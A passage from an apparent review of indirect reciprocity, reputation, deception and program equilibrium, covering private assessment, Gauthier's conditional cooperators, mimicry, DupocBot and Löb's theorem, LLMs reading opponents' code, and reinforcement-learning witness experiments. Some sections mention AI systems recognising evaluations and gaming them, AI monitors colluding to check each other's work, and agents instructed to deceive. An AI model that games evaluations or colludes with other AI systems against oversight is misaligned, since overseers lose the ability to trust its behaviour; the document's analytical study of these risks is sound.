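The group has now split into two camps, with A, B and C against D and E. Of the 20 opinions the five agents hold of each other, 12 are bad, so if donors and recipients keep meeting at random, 60% of meetings will end in a refusal. Yet every agent has, in its own view, followed the rule correctly.

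Suppose D now helps E. Under stern judging, A, B and C see D helping a bad agent and still think D is bad, so the split remains. Simple standing would have led to the same four refusals, but its observers approve of help to anyone, so A, B and C would think well of D again. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, identify this as a way for agents to reach agreement without talking. They simulated 171 strategies in populations of 100 and found that some produced far more agreement than chance would. If 60% of opinions are good and all are independent, two agents agree about a third 52% of the time. This rises to 100% if everybody thinks well of the same 60% of agents.

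### Private opinions in evolving populations

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested each of the leading eight in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In each simulation, 50 agents could follow the rule being tested, help everyone or help nobody. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an act, and every observer had a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. Occasionally, an agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and was more likely to copy the other's strategy if the other had earned more. In rare mutations, an agent switched to a random strategy.

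Agents followed consistent standing, the most successful rule, 89% of the time. The figure was 30% for standing, 24% for staying, and below 1% for simple standing, L4, L5 and stern judging. Judging reached 50%, but its followers came to see everyone as bad and never helped. If agents had shared a record, stern judging would easily have been stable at this error rate and benefit.

The four least successful rules all let a bad agent gain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad agent, so defectors can clear their names by refusing each other. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated fixed populations with equal numbers of rule-followers, unconditional helpers and defectors. On average, the rule-followers saw 31% of defectors as good under simple standing and 50%, no better than chance, under stern judging.

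The standing and staying rules led to much the same cycle as image scoring. Unconditional helpers replaced the rule-followers, defectors replaced the helpers, and the rule-followers eventually returned. Defectors were the hardest of the three to displace, so the population spent most of its time defecting.

Even consistent standing rarely produced an average cooperation rate above 65%. Its followers always recover from a single disagreement, but they can take so long that new errors occur first. When everyone saw every act, cooperation among the rule's followers still fell below 70% once the error rate passed 5%. Some mutant rules that differed from consistent standing in only one respect could also invade.

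### Bringing opinions back together

Disagreement can undermine cooperation even when nobody's opinions are worse than anyone else's. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, prove that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if opinions are statistically independent. A donor's reputation depends on what the observer thinks of the recipient, and if opinions are independent, the donor's own view of the recipient doesn't help predict the observer's. A donor that helps only the recipients it thinks are good therefore looks the same to the observer as one that helps at random. If helping improves the donor's reputation enough to be worthwhile, the donor should help everyone, and otherwise it should help nobody. Either way, it gains nothing by treating good and bad recipients differently, as indirect reciprocity requires. The proof assumes that the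 population contains at most two strategies, so a stable mixture of three or more remains possible.

Murase and Hilbe measure agreement by the chance that one agent thinks well of a third, given that another agent does. In a gossip model they analyse, agents repeatedly adopt each other's opinions about third parties. Opinions are independent without gossip and approach a single shared view as gossip continues. Agents who see the same act are also more likely to reach the same verdict. Agents can sustain cooperation more easily when their opinions are more closely aligned, so gossip helps even if some of the opinions it spreads are wrong.

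A public institution could keep a single record of reputations. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) describes the original leading-eight model as having a central authority that watches everyone and assigns reputations. The evidence that such an institution would work is therefore the success of the leading-eight rules under public assessment. However, in the model the authority costs nothing to run, and nobody can bribe or deceive it.

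Another approach makes opinions less sensitive to a single act. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), agents give each other graded scores and help those above a threshold. One misread act doesn't necessarily push a well-regarded agent below the threshold, so small disagreements can disappear before they lead an agent to refuse help.

Agents can also forgive some refusals. Under generous scoring, which Glynatsi and colleagues analyse, helping always earns a good reputation, and refusing earns one with probability 1 − c/b if there are no errors. With b = 3 and c = 1, observers forgive two refusals in three, so the expected penalty for refusing is 3 × 1/3 = 1, exactly what refusing saves. Agents no longer lose by punishing a cheat, but they also gain nothing by helping a good partner. Every strategy earns the same against a population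 that uses this rule, so defectors can spread by chance.

Tolerance therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021), which treats reputation as a continuous scale rather than as good or bad, finds that cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost when reputations respond less to observed behaviour or when donors respond less to a recipient's reputation.

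### A rule that survives private assessment

Cooperation can be stable even under private assessment. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) analysed all 16 second-order rules. In their model, everyone in a large population sees every act but judges it independently and sometimes wrongly. Only three rules can be evolutionarily stable: simple standing, shunning (under which any dealing with a bad recipient earns a bad reputation) and regarding everyone as bad. Shunning is stable only under narrow conditions.

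With a 10% error rate, simple standing resists invasion by all the other rules when the benefit of helping is three times the cost. Image scoring can invade when the ratio is 1.1, and unconditional helpers can when it is 20. Stern judging is never stable, because errors accumulate until half the population thinks well of any given agent, including defectors.

This result need not contradict the simulations in which agents followed simple standing less than 1% of the time, because the two studies address different questions. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki start with a population in which everyone follows simple standing and test whether a small group using another rule can do better. Hilbe and colleagues let the population move between strategies over a long period. Once everyone defected, simple standing almost never returned, partly because defectors earned good reputations by refusing each other.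 The errors also differ. Hilbe and colleagues' agents can misread an act, while Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's see it correctly but can assign the wrong reputation. Simple standing may therefore protect existing cooperation but be unable to establish it.

### Five kinds of inaccurate information

These models include several types of error, not all with the same effect. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Kim and Murase (2025) compare five of them, assuming a shared record. They also let donors give up some of their own payoff to reduce a bad recipient's, instead of only refusing to help. In the table, e is the probability of the error, and the thresholds in the last three rows are for simple standing and stern judging.

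| Inaccuracy | b/c must exceed | Threshold at e = 0.2 | Does costly punishment help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the act, and the donor's reputation stays the same | 1 | 1 | Not needed |
| The recipient's reputation is unavailable | 1/(1 − e) | 1.25 | Yes |
| The donor receives the wrong reputation | 1/(1 − 2e) | 1.67 | No |
| The donor means to help but fails to | 1/(1 − e) | 1.25 | No |
| Observers take a refusal for help | 1/(1 − e) | 1.25 | Yes |

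Missed observations don't change the expected penalty for refusing to help, which is still b, because two effects cancel out. If observers see only one act in ten, a refusal is one-tenth as likely to damage the donor's reputation, but any damage lasts ten times as long on average because the donor has to wait for somebody to see it help.

When observers mistake a refusal for help, there is no such compensation. The donor avoids a bad reputation or, if it already had one, loses it. If observers misread nine refusals in ten, the benefit of help must be more than ten times its cost.

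A "detection rate" of 10% could therefore describe either a monitor that sees few acts or one that records most refusals as help. Cooperation is much easier to sustain with the first kind of monitor. With the second, however patient the agents are, the detection rate has to exceed c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1. Under the permanent exclusion discussed earlier, a rate of 0.056 was enough at γ = 0.9. The second monitor needs a higher rate because an agent with a bad reputation can recover by helping once, so it loses much less when caught than an agent that loses all future help.

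If a recipient's reputation is unavailable, donors should assume it is good, as Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators do. The condition is also the same as theirs, because 1 − e is the probability of knowing a recipient's reputation.

Costly punishment works best when agents rarely have to use it. It helps when cheats may go unnoticed, because it makes getting caught worse and rarely harms cooperators. If cooperators often fail to help or get bad reputations by mistake, they receive much of the punishment, and average payoffs can fall below those from universal defection.

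The result for missed observations holds only if agents share a single record and stay in the population long enough to recover from a bad reputation. Under private assessment, agents agree less when they observe less, and if only one agent sees each act, their opinions may become completely independent. If they do, Murase and Hilbe's proof rules out stable cooperation.

### What the models assume

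Agents in each of these studies are limited to a fixed set of strategies. Hilbe and colleagues' main simulations use three at a time, and Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's analysis covers 16. A rule that is stable against every strategy in the set may fail against one outside it. In Glynatsi and colleagues' model, mutants can change how they act but not how anyone assesses them, because the whole population shares the assessment rule.

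The agents also learn by imitation rather than from individual rewards. In Hilbe and colleagues' model, they copy others who have earned more, and the researchers average those earnings over a million or more rounds played with fixed strategies. A delayed penalty lowers that average even if no agent connects it to the refusal that caused it. A reinforcement learner has to make that connection while its partners are changing too. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) replaces imitation with Q-learning, though it still prescribes the assessment rule.

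Most of the models also assume honest reporting. Observers make mistakes, but they do not spread false rumours about rivals or hide their friends' defections. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that observers may mistake refusals for help because defectors deceive them, but their model keeps the probability of this mistake fixed even when deception becomes more profitable. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. When information from third parties became unreliable, players tended to ignore it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) treats what an agent reports about others as a separate decision from whether the agent helps.

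## Agents that can read each other's decision rules

Reputation does not protect against an agent that has not yet cheated anyone. If agents could see how a partner makes decisions, they could refuse to cooperate with one that would cheat. Defecting might then bring no advantage even in a single meeting, because the other agent would respond to the defector's decision rule in the same round.

### People who are partly transparent

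The philosopher David Gauthier applied this idea to people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He assumed that people can often, but not always, tell what sort of person they are dealing with. He then asked whether a selfish person would do better to become a conditional cooperator, who cooperates only with people who seem to be conditional cooperators too.

Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. With the payoffs used so far, these are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that a share x of the population are conditional cooperators and the rest always defect. Two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A defector fools a conditional cooperator into cooperating with probability q, and otherwise both defect. The average payoffs are then

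Conditional cooperator: P + xp(R − P) − (1 − x)q(P − S)

Defector: P + xq(T − P)

Conditional cooperators do better when

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − x)/x) × (P − S)/(R − P).

The first term on the right reflects what defectors gain by fooling conditional cooperators. The second reflects what conditional cooperators lose when fooled, and it grows as they become rarer. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, p/q has to exceed 2 if half the population are conditional cooperators, and 6 if a tenth are.

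For example, let p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, a ratio of 4. In an evenly split population, conditional cooperators earn 1.7 on average and defectors earn 1.3. If conditional cooperators make up only a tenth of the population, they earn 0.98 and defectors earn 1.06. The two groups earn the same when conditional cooperators make up a sixth of the population. Below that share they would die out, even though they recognise each other just as well.

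Conditional cooperators need fairly accurate judgement when agents meet only once. When p = 0.8 and the population is evenly split, they have to detect more than 60% of defectors. In the repeated game with γ = 0.9, a detection rate of 36% was enough at a comparable false-alarm rate of 20%, because a defector risked losing many rounds of help.

### Mimicry

The values of p and q are fixed in Gauthier's condition, but defectors benefit from becoming harder to recognise. In the evenly split population above, raising q from 0.2 to 0.4 increases a defector's average payoff from 1.3 to 1.6 and reduces a conditional cooperator's from 1.7 to 1.6, which removes the advantage of cooperating. Natural selection or learning could therefore produce mimics, which look like cooperators but defect.

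*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models a population in which preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Each individual has preferences, which may differ from its actual payoffs, and a level of cognitive sophistication, which reduces its payoff as it rises. When two individuals meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver knows its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about its intended action. If the deception fails, or if both are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium given those preferences.

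Heller and Mohlin prove that, in almost all games where players can punish each other, an efficient outcome (one with the highest total payoff) can be stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the "effective cost of deception". To find this cost, they divide the cost of each higher level of sophistication by the probability that someone at that level deceives someone at the lowest level, and take the smallest result.

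In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the gain from deviating is 1. If becoming a skilled deceiver costs 0.6 per game and the deception works half the time, the effective cost is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which exceeds the gain, so cooperation is stable. If the deception works three times in four, the effective cost falls to 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, and cooperation is no longer stable because a deceiver gains 0.75 on average, more than the cost of 0.6.

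Universal defection is not stable in this model either, because a mutant can defect against everyone else but cooperate with its own kind. Economists call this the "secret handshake". If deception takes little effort, the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has no population that is stable in the theorem's sense. This result depends on equally sophisticated individuals always reading each other correctly, so nobody in the main model faces a deceiver as skilled as themselves.

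### Programs that read programs

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Tennenholtz's examples, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 3. If one of them switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium outcome even when the game is played only once, although two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

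CliqueBot is also fragile. If one player renames a variable, the two programs still do the same thing but no longer match, and both defect. A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written.

DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is such a program. It searches for a proof, up to k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof system proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

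Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This outcome is less obvious because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to create an endless regress that should end in mutual defection.

Let F be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself". If F has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes F true. This follows from the code, so the proof system can prove that if F is provable, then F is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.

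The usual proof of Löb's theorem constructs a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then F is true". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove L and can prove that L is provable, so it can prove F. Since F is true if it is provable, F is true. This proves that if L is provable, then F is true. That statement is equivalent to L, so L is provable, and therefore F is too. A bounded version of the theorem accounts for proof length and shows that a proof of F fits within the limit when k is large. Both copies of DupocBot find this proof and cooperate.

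A program that cooperates by default can do worse. CupodBot, or "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", is DupocBot with the two acts swapped. The proof system treats the names of the acts symmetrically, so swapping them throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Because DupocBot cooperates with its copy, CupodBot defects against its own. By the same symmetry, the two programs must choose opposite acts when they meet. No program can exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues used this argument to settle an open problem about the pair, and checked their results in the proof assistant Lean.

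They established how these programs behave by reasoning, without running them. Searching all proofs up to the limit would take impractically long, and the theorem does not give the value of k at which cooperation begins.

### Undetectable deviations

In practice, agents rarely see each other's complete code. They may know only which company another agent comes from, or be able to test it without seeing how it works. Duclaux and colleagues represent this partial transparency by giving each program a belief, which assigns a probability to each program its opponent might have submitted. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but different programs can lead to the same belief.

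They say that a player has undetectable deviations if the following holds for every program the player might submit, every belief that program might receive and every possible act. There must be a substitute program that

- gives the opponent the same belief as the original program did, and
- chooses that act when it receives that belief.

In a pure program equilibrium, players do not randomise between programs. If both players can deviate undetectably, the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the pure equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

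Suppose two programs cooperate with each other, and one player replaces its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but defects. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so the player who switched earns 4 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. In any other game, the same substitution lets a player switch to its best reply without affecting the opponent's act, so in equilibrium both players must already be choosing best replies. Conversely, players can reproduce any pure equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that always choose the equilibrium acts.

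Gauthier's condition leads to the same conclusion. If defectors look exactly like conditional cooperators, then p = q and their ratio is 1. The right-hand side is always greater than 1 because T is greater than R, so the condition fails and defectors do better whatever their share of the population.

The theorem applies to games played once. If agents meet again, records of past acts can still deter a defection that was undetectable beforehand.

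Testing an agent before dealing with it may not solve the problem. If the opponent sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the program's owner can change what it does on all other inputs without anyone noticing. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if the program cannot tell them from real interactions, and that AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated raise the same concern.

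Undetectable deviations are a demanding condition, because for every program and every act, there must be a program that takes that act and looks the same to opponents as the original. So with two acts and eight programs, opponents can hold at most four different beliefs. But removing undetectable deviations does not guarantee cooperation, since opponents may not respond to small differences in what they observe.

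### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues tested this with a library of eight programs. Four were DupocBot, CupodBot, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. The other four simulate how the opponent would treat particular programs. One, for instance, cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, each one point lower than in the example above. They calculated every equilibrium, then used the replicator dynamics to see which equilibria populations reached from 1,000 random starting mixtures.

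When programs could see each other completely, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. Universal defection was still an equilibrium, but DupocBot can spread from a very small share among defectors because it earns as much against a defector as another defector would, and more against another DupocBot. In Gauthier's terms, q = 0, so conditional cooperators need no minimum share.

The result depended slightly on which programs were available. When the researchers added two "troll" programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One troll cooperates with every program except DupocBot, so it helps defectors but not the program that restrains them.

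Under partial transparency, each program had a belief that put the most weight on its opponent's true program and less on programs further from it. A behavioural measure of distance counts the opponents against which two programs act differently, and a syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, adjusted for length. The transparency level t is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes, from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so at t = 0.48 the belief removes about 1.4 bits of uncertainty.

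Each program also had a caution level α. It cooperated only if it believed, with probability at least α, that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it were sure of the opponent's identity. The researchers tested transparency levels in steps of 0.01, and the table shows the lowest level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium existed.

| Caution α | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
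|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With α = 0.8 and the behavioural measure, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection, while at t = 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. At the other caution levels too, all populations cooperated fully at or above the threshold and none did below it. Populations below the threshold nearly always ended in universal defection. In three narrow ranges with the behavioural measure, they instead cycled between programs, and about 20% of encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

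Whenever t was above zero, each of the eight programs produced a different belief, so no deviation was undetectable in the theorem's sense. Below the thresholds, however, the differences were too small to change what cautious opponents did. Partial visibility can therefore have no effect until it is good enough to change a partner's decision.

The exact thresholds are specific to this library. All programs in a population had the same caution level, so none could gain by being slightly more trusting or suspicious than the rest. The library was also fixed, which prevented the mimicry that Heller and Mohlin study. A new program that defected but stayed close to DupocBot on the distance measure could raise the transparency needed for cooperation. The outcomes of some encounters depend on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs. If the answer is the opposite of what the researchers assumed,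 populations still cooperate at high transparency, but cautious populations also have cooperative equilibria in separate ranges of low transparency.

Duclaux and colleagues have in mind an application where cooperation is undesirable. AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work could collude instead, and limiting what they know about each other might prevent this.

### Learners that predict each other

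The replicator dynamics select among finished programs. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, asked whether reinforcement learners could develop conditional cooperation themselves. Two learners repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, and each could predict how the other would act towards it. Each learner's policy had four probabilities: how often it predicted the opponent before acting, and how often it cooperated after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection and without predicting. To stop the learners from predicting each other's predictions forever, each had to act without a prediction at least once in 1,000 decisions.

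After each game, simple gradient learners adjusted these probabilities to increase their own expected payoff against an unchanged opponent. They ended up defecting, even though they could have learned to reward cooperation and punish defection.

Hutter started the learners with a cooperative policy, in which they predicted their opponent's act about 95% of the time and usually copied the prediction. Cooperation was high at first but began to decline after a few hundred updates. Against a partner that nearly always reciprocates, cooperating unconditionally earns slightly more than copying, because it avoids retaliation after the occasional predicted defection. Both learners therefore predicted less often, which gave each other less reason to cooperate. Unconditional helpers undermined image scoring in much the same way.

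Opponent-aware learners did much better. They accounted for how changing their own policy would affect the opponent's next update, so they could learn that rewarding cooperation would make the opponent cooperate more. Hutter ran 100 experiments at each setting, with 1,000 updates in each. Cooperation was almost certain when the learners assumed that the opponent's updates were about three times their actual size. When they assumed the correct size, the two learners still averaged 29.2 and 28.7, close to the 30 that full cooperation would give. Cooperation also remained stable at this setting when they started with the cooperative policy.

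These learners had the unusual advantage of knowing the opponent's policy and payoffs, and they calculated their updates from an exact formula instead of learning from the outcomes of individual games. Their success was also specific to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the game of chicken, where the best response to a defector is to cooperate, opponent-aware learners sometimes tried to force each other to give way and ended up with the worst outcome for both.

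### Reading code in practice

Proof-based programs work because their programmers design them for each other, but reading a stranger's code is harder. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. Analysing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. One alternative is to simulate the opponent, but two programs that simulate each other can loop forever. A 2014 tournament therefore gave entrants a protected built-in way to run simulations.

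Language models can read code without needing a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best performer on the original code, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings, so it was not just recognising well-known strategies by name. Models made more mistakes with programs that acted randomly. The test covered only one kind of opponent, so a program that cooperates with unconditional cooperators but betrays everyone else would have counted as cooperative.

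The researchers then had the language model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the model saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program. The two new programs could read each other's code as they played ten rounds. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it would help. They repeated each pairing ten times, using both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

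A second language model classified the programs. By its labels, agents told to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints with any frequency. They did not earn much more than their opponents. All three types of agent generally earned the most against cooperative agents, whose own payoffs were somewhat lower against the other two types.

Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and relied on the history of play, much like tit-for-tat. The agents still responded to each other between stages, and only 9.9% of later programs showed no connection to the opponent's previous program. So they were mostly reacting to past code and moves, not to the rule their opponent was about to use. Every agent in these experiments could see code, so the results also do not show how much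 seeing it contributed to cooperation.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate which type of agent would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff always took over. Readable code therefore did not consistently favour cooperation, even when the same model wrote all the programs.

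### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaces the code with short documents. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each player submits a document describing how it will decide. One player, the dictator, can take a whole endowment of 60 or split it equally with the recipient, who has no say. A language model reads both documents and applies the dictator's strategy. Payoffs grow with the logarithm of the amount received, so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much.

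Nine strategies played every possible pairing in both roles, including against themselves. The total payoffs of five of them were:

| Strategy | When it shares | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative, but not towards defectors | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.7 |
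| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. The seven conditional strategies identified it from its document and did not share with it, although it had no history and they would never meet it again.

The readings were fairly consistent across models. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions, and when Glass repeated the tournament with two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it in 79 of the 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. The disagreements concerned difficult judgements about how a strategy treats third parties. The model also had to resolve circular cases, such as Mirror meeting Mirror, where both sharing and taking are consistent with the rule. It chose sharing. Löb's theorem shows that DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself, but Mirror's cooperation depended on how the model interpreted the intentions of the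 strategy's author.

Accurate reading did not prevent all conflict. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous supports defectors, and Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry therefore do not share with each other, although both are designed to reward cooperation. In a population model with strong selection, Generous almost disappeared from about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures, while Chivalry protected it in the other 20%. Almost everyone shared in both outcomes. Universal selfishness was also an equilibrium of the tournament game, but the population model ruled it out by always keeping every strategy present in at least small numbers.

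Mimicry was also impossible in the tournament. A player could not publish one strategy and follow another, because the language model worked out each decision from the player's document. Glass acknowledges that outside the game, others would have to investigate how an AI system really decides, and that the system might adjust its behaviour to do well in those investigations.

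## Reinforcement learning experiments that vary what agents can see

Most artificial agents have to judge each other by their actions, not their code. The theory so far shows when responding to those actions can sustain cooperation, but it usually assumes that agents already know how to respond. Reinforcement learners have to discover from rewards alone that a partner's record predicts its behaviour and that their own record affects their later rewards.

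### One witness per game

Leung and colleagues compared games with and without witnesses. In their main experiment, 30 Q-learners each remember the last act they know each of the other 29 took. Training consists of thousands of episodes, each several rounds long. In every round, each agent takes a turn at the following steps:

1. The agent consults its memory and chooses a partner, who cannot refuse.
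2. The program picks a third agent at random as the witness.
3. Each player looks up the last act it knows the other took, then cooperates or defects.
4. Both players update their Q-values for the act they chose and their estimates of how good the other is as a partner.
5. Each player remembers what the other did, and the witness remembers what both did.

Each agent needs only four Q-values to play the game. To choose a partner, it uses a small neural network that estimates the value of each possible partner, because 29 remembered acts can form more than 500 million combinations. Choosing a partner brings no immediate reward, so the network learns from the rewards that follow. The discount factor is 1, which gives later rewards full weight.

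With direct experience alone, exploitation became the most common outcome after about 5,000 episodes, and most agents ended up always defecting. With witnesses, the population went through four phases:

| Episodes | Outcomes of games | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | Exploitation is most common, followed by mutual cooperation | All four possible strategies are about equally common |
| 1,000 to 12,500 | Mutual defection becomes rare, while exploitation and mutual cooperation are about equal | Slightly fewer agents always cooperate |
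| 12,500 to 17,000 | Mutual cooperation rises sharply | Tit-for-tat spreads |
| After 17,000 | Over 90% of games end in mutual cooperation | Tit-for-tat is most common, followed by always cooperating |

The four strategies are always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat and its reverse. In the second phase, defectors learned to find and exploit agents that always cooperated. Tit-for-tat agents also cooperate with those agents but defect against known defectors. As tit-for-tat spread, defecting earned less reward, and the remaining defectors gradually learned to cooperate.

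When agents can witness each other's acts, tit-for-tat combines direct and indirect reciprocity, because the last act an agent saw another take may have been directed at somebody else. A witness who sees an agent punish a defector remembers only that the agent defected. Image scoring has the same weakness. It seems to have done little harm here, perhaps because the memory lasts only until the witness next sees the agent act.

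When tit-for-tat succeeds, it also encourages unconditional cooperation, which defectors can exploit. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* proves that, for two Q-learners in a repeated donation game, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate if γ > c/b. When Leung and colleagues raised the exploration rate from 1% to 5%, more agents always cooperated, and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. Random moves alone cannot explain such a low rate, because two agents that both prefer to cooperate would still do so in about 95% of games. A higher learning rate had a similar effect.

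Lowering the exploration rate to 0.5% delayed the rise in cooperation from episode 12,500 to about episode 25,000, so the rise would not have appeared in an experiment that stopped at episode 20,000.

### How many agents need to know

After a game with one witness, two of the other 29 agents (about 7%) know what a given player did. Without a witness, only the partner knows (3.4%). In a population of 50, the share with one witness is 4.1%, and mutual cooperation fell to about 85%. Adding a second witness raised the share to 6.1% and brought mutual cooperation back above 90%.

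The share of informed agents cannot fully explain the differences in cooperation. A population of 30 without witnesses reached at most a little over 40% mutual cooperation, although its share of informed agents was nearly as high as in a population of 50 with one witness. The difference may depend on whom the information is about. Agents in populations without witnesses chose an average of only 1.5 different partners per episode, so much of what they learned was about agents they already knew. Witnesses learn about agents they have not chosen to meet, and agents in populations with witnesses chose an average of 4.26 different partners.

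Leung and colleagues also varied the amount of information more directly, by changing the probability that an agent could use the latest act of any other agent. Otherwise, the agent had to rely on its own experience. A probability of 0.3 was enough to bring mutual cooperation to about 85%. Higher probabilities mainly made cooperation emerge faster, and at 0.8 the results matched those of earlier experiments in which everyone's last act was public.

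### Seeing cheats and avoiding them

Agents that know about a cheat can choose another partner or defect when they meet the cheat. Leung and colleagues' agents could do both. The experiment has no condition with witnesses and randomly assigned partners, so it cannot separate the effect of visibility from the effect of being able to avoid cheats. Partner choice clearly matters, since similar learners in earlier work mostly ended in mutual defection when they met at random.

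Retaliation probably mattered too. A chosen agent cannot refuse to play, so a defector that everyone avoids can still pick a victim in every round. Only the victim's own defection can make those games less profitable for the defector.

The payoffs also make partner choice unusually powerful. They are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so an extra game never lowers an agent's total reward. A cooperator that meets a defector earns 0, the same as if nobody had chosen it. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where every payoff is 1 lower, the cooperator would lose 1. Adding a constant to every payoff makes no difference when each agent plays a fixed number of games, but here it increases the reward for being chosen often. Leung and colleagues say that future work should test other rewards.

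*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compared chosen partners with random ones. The researchers gave five learning agents public reputation scores, which rose by one when an agent cooperated and fell by one when it defected. In the main experiments, agents could also punish their own partner, a player in someone else's game, or both. Punishing a cooperator damaged the punisher's reputation, while punishing a defector improved it. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times.

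Punishing one's own partner promoted cooperation, and it worked better when agents could choose partners by reputation. But when this was the only kind of punishment, agents saw reputations only when choosing partners, so adding partner choice also gave them more information. This comparison therefore has the same problem as the one with witnesses.

Punishment by third parties led to more cooperation than punishment by partners, and combining the two produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. Here, too, the conditions differed in what agents could see. Agents in the conditions with third-party punishment could see reputations while playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, because this had helped them in preliminary tests. But cooperation fell when agents could also see reputations while deciding whether to punish.

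Dasgupta and Musolesi report that reputations and past experience were not enough to produce cooperation. Under one of their two payment schemes, punishing a defector gave the punisher a net gain of 2, so agents would have had a reason to punish even if it had no effect on anyone's later behaviour.

### Learners that ignored reputations

An older paper, *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), tested public reputations without partner choice. Ten Q-learners played a two-way donation game with random partners. A central authority with an error rate of only 0.1% gave each agent a good or bad reputation using stern judging, which approves of helping good agents and refusing bad ones. The researchers averaged their results over 20 runs, each with 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters.

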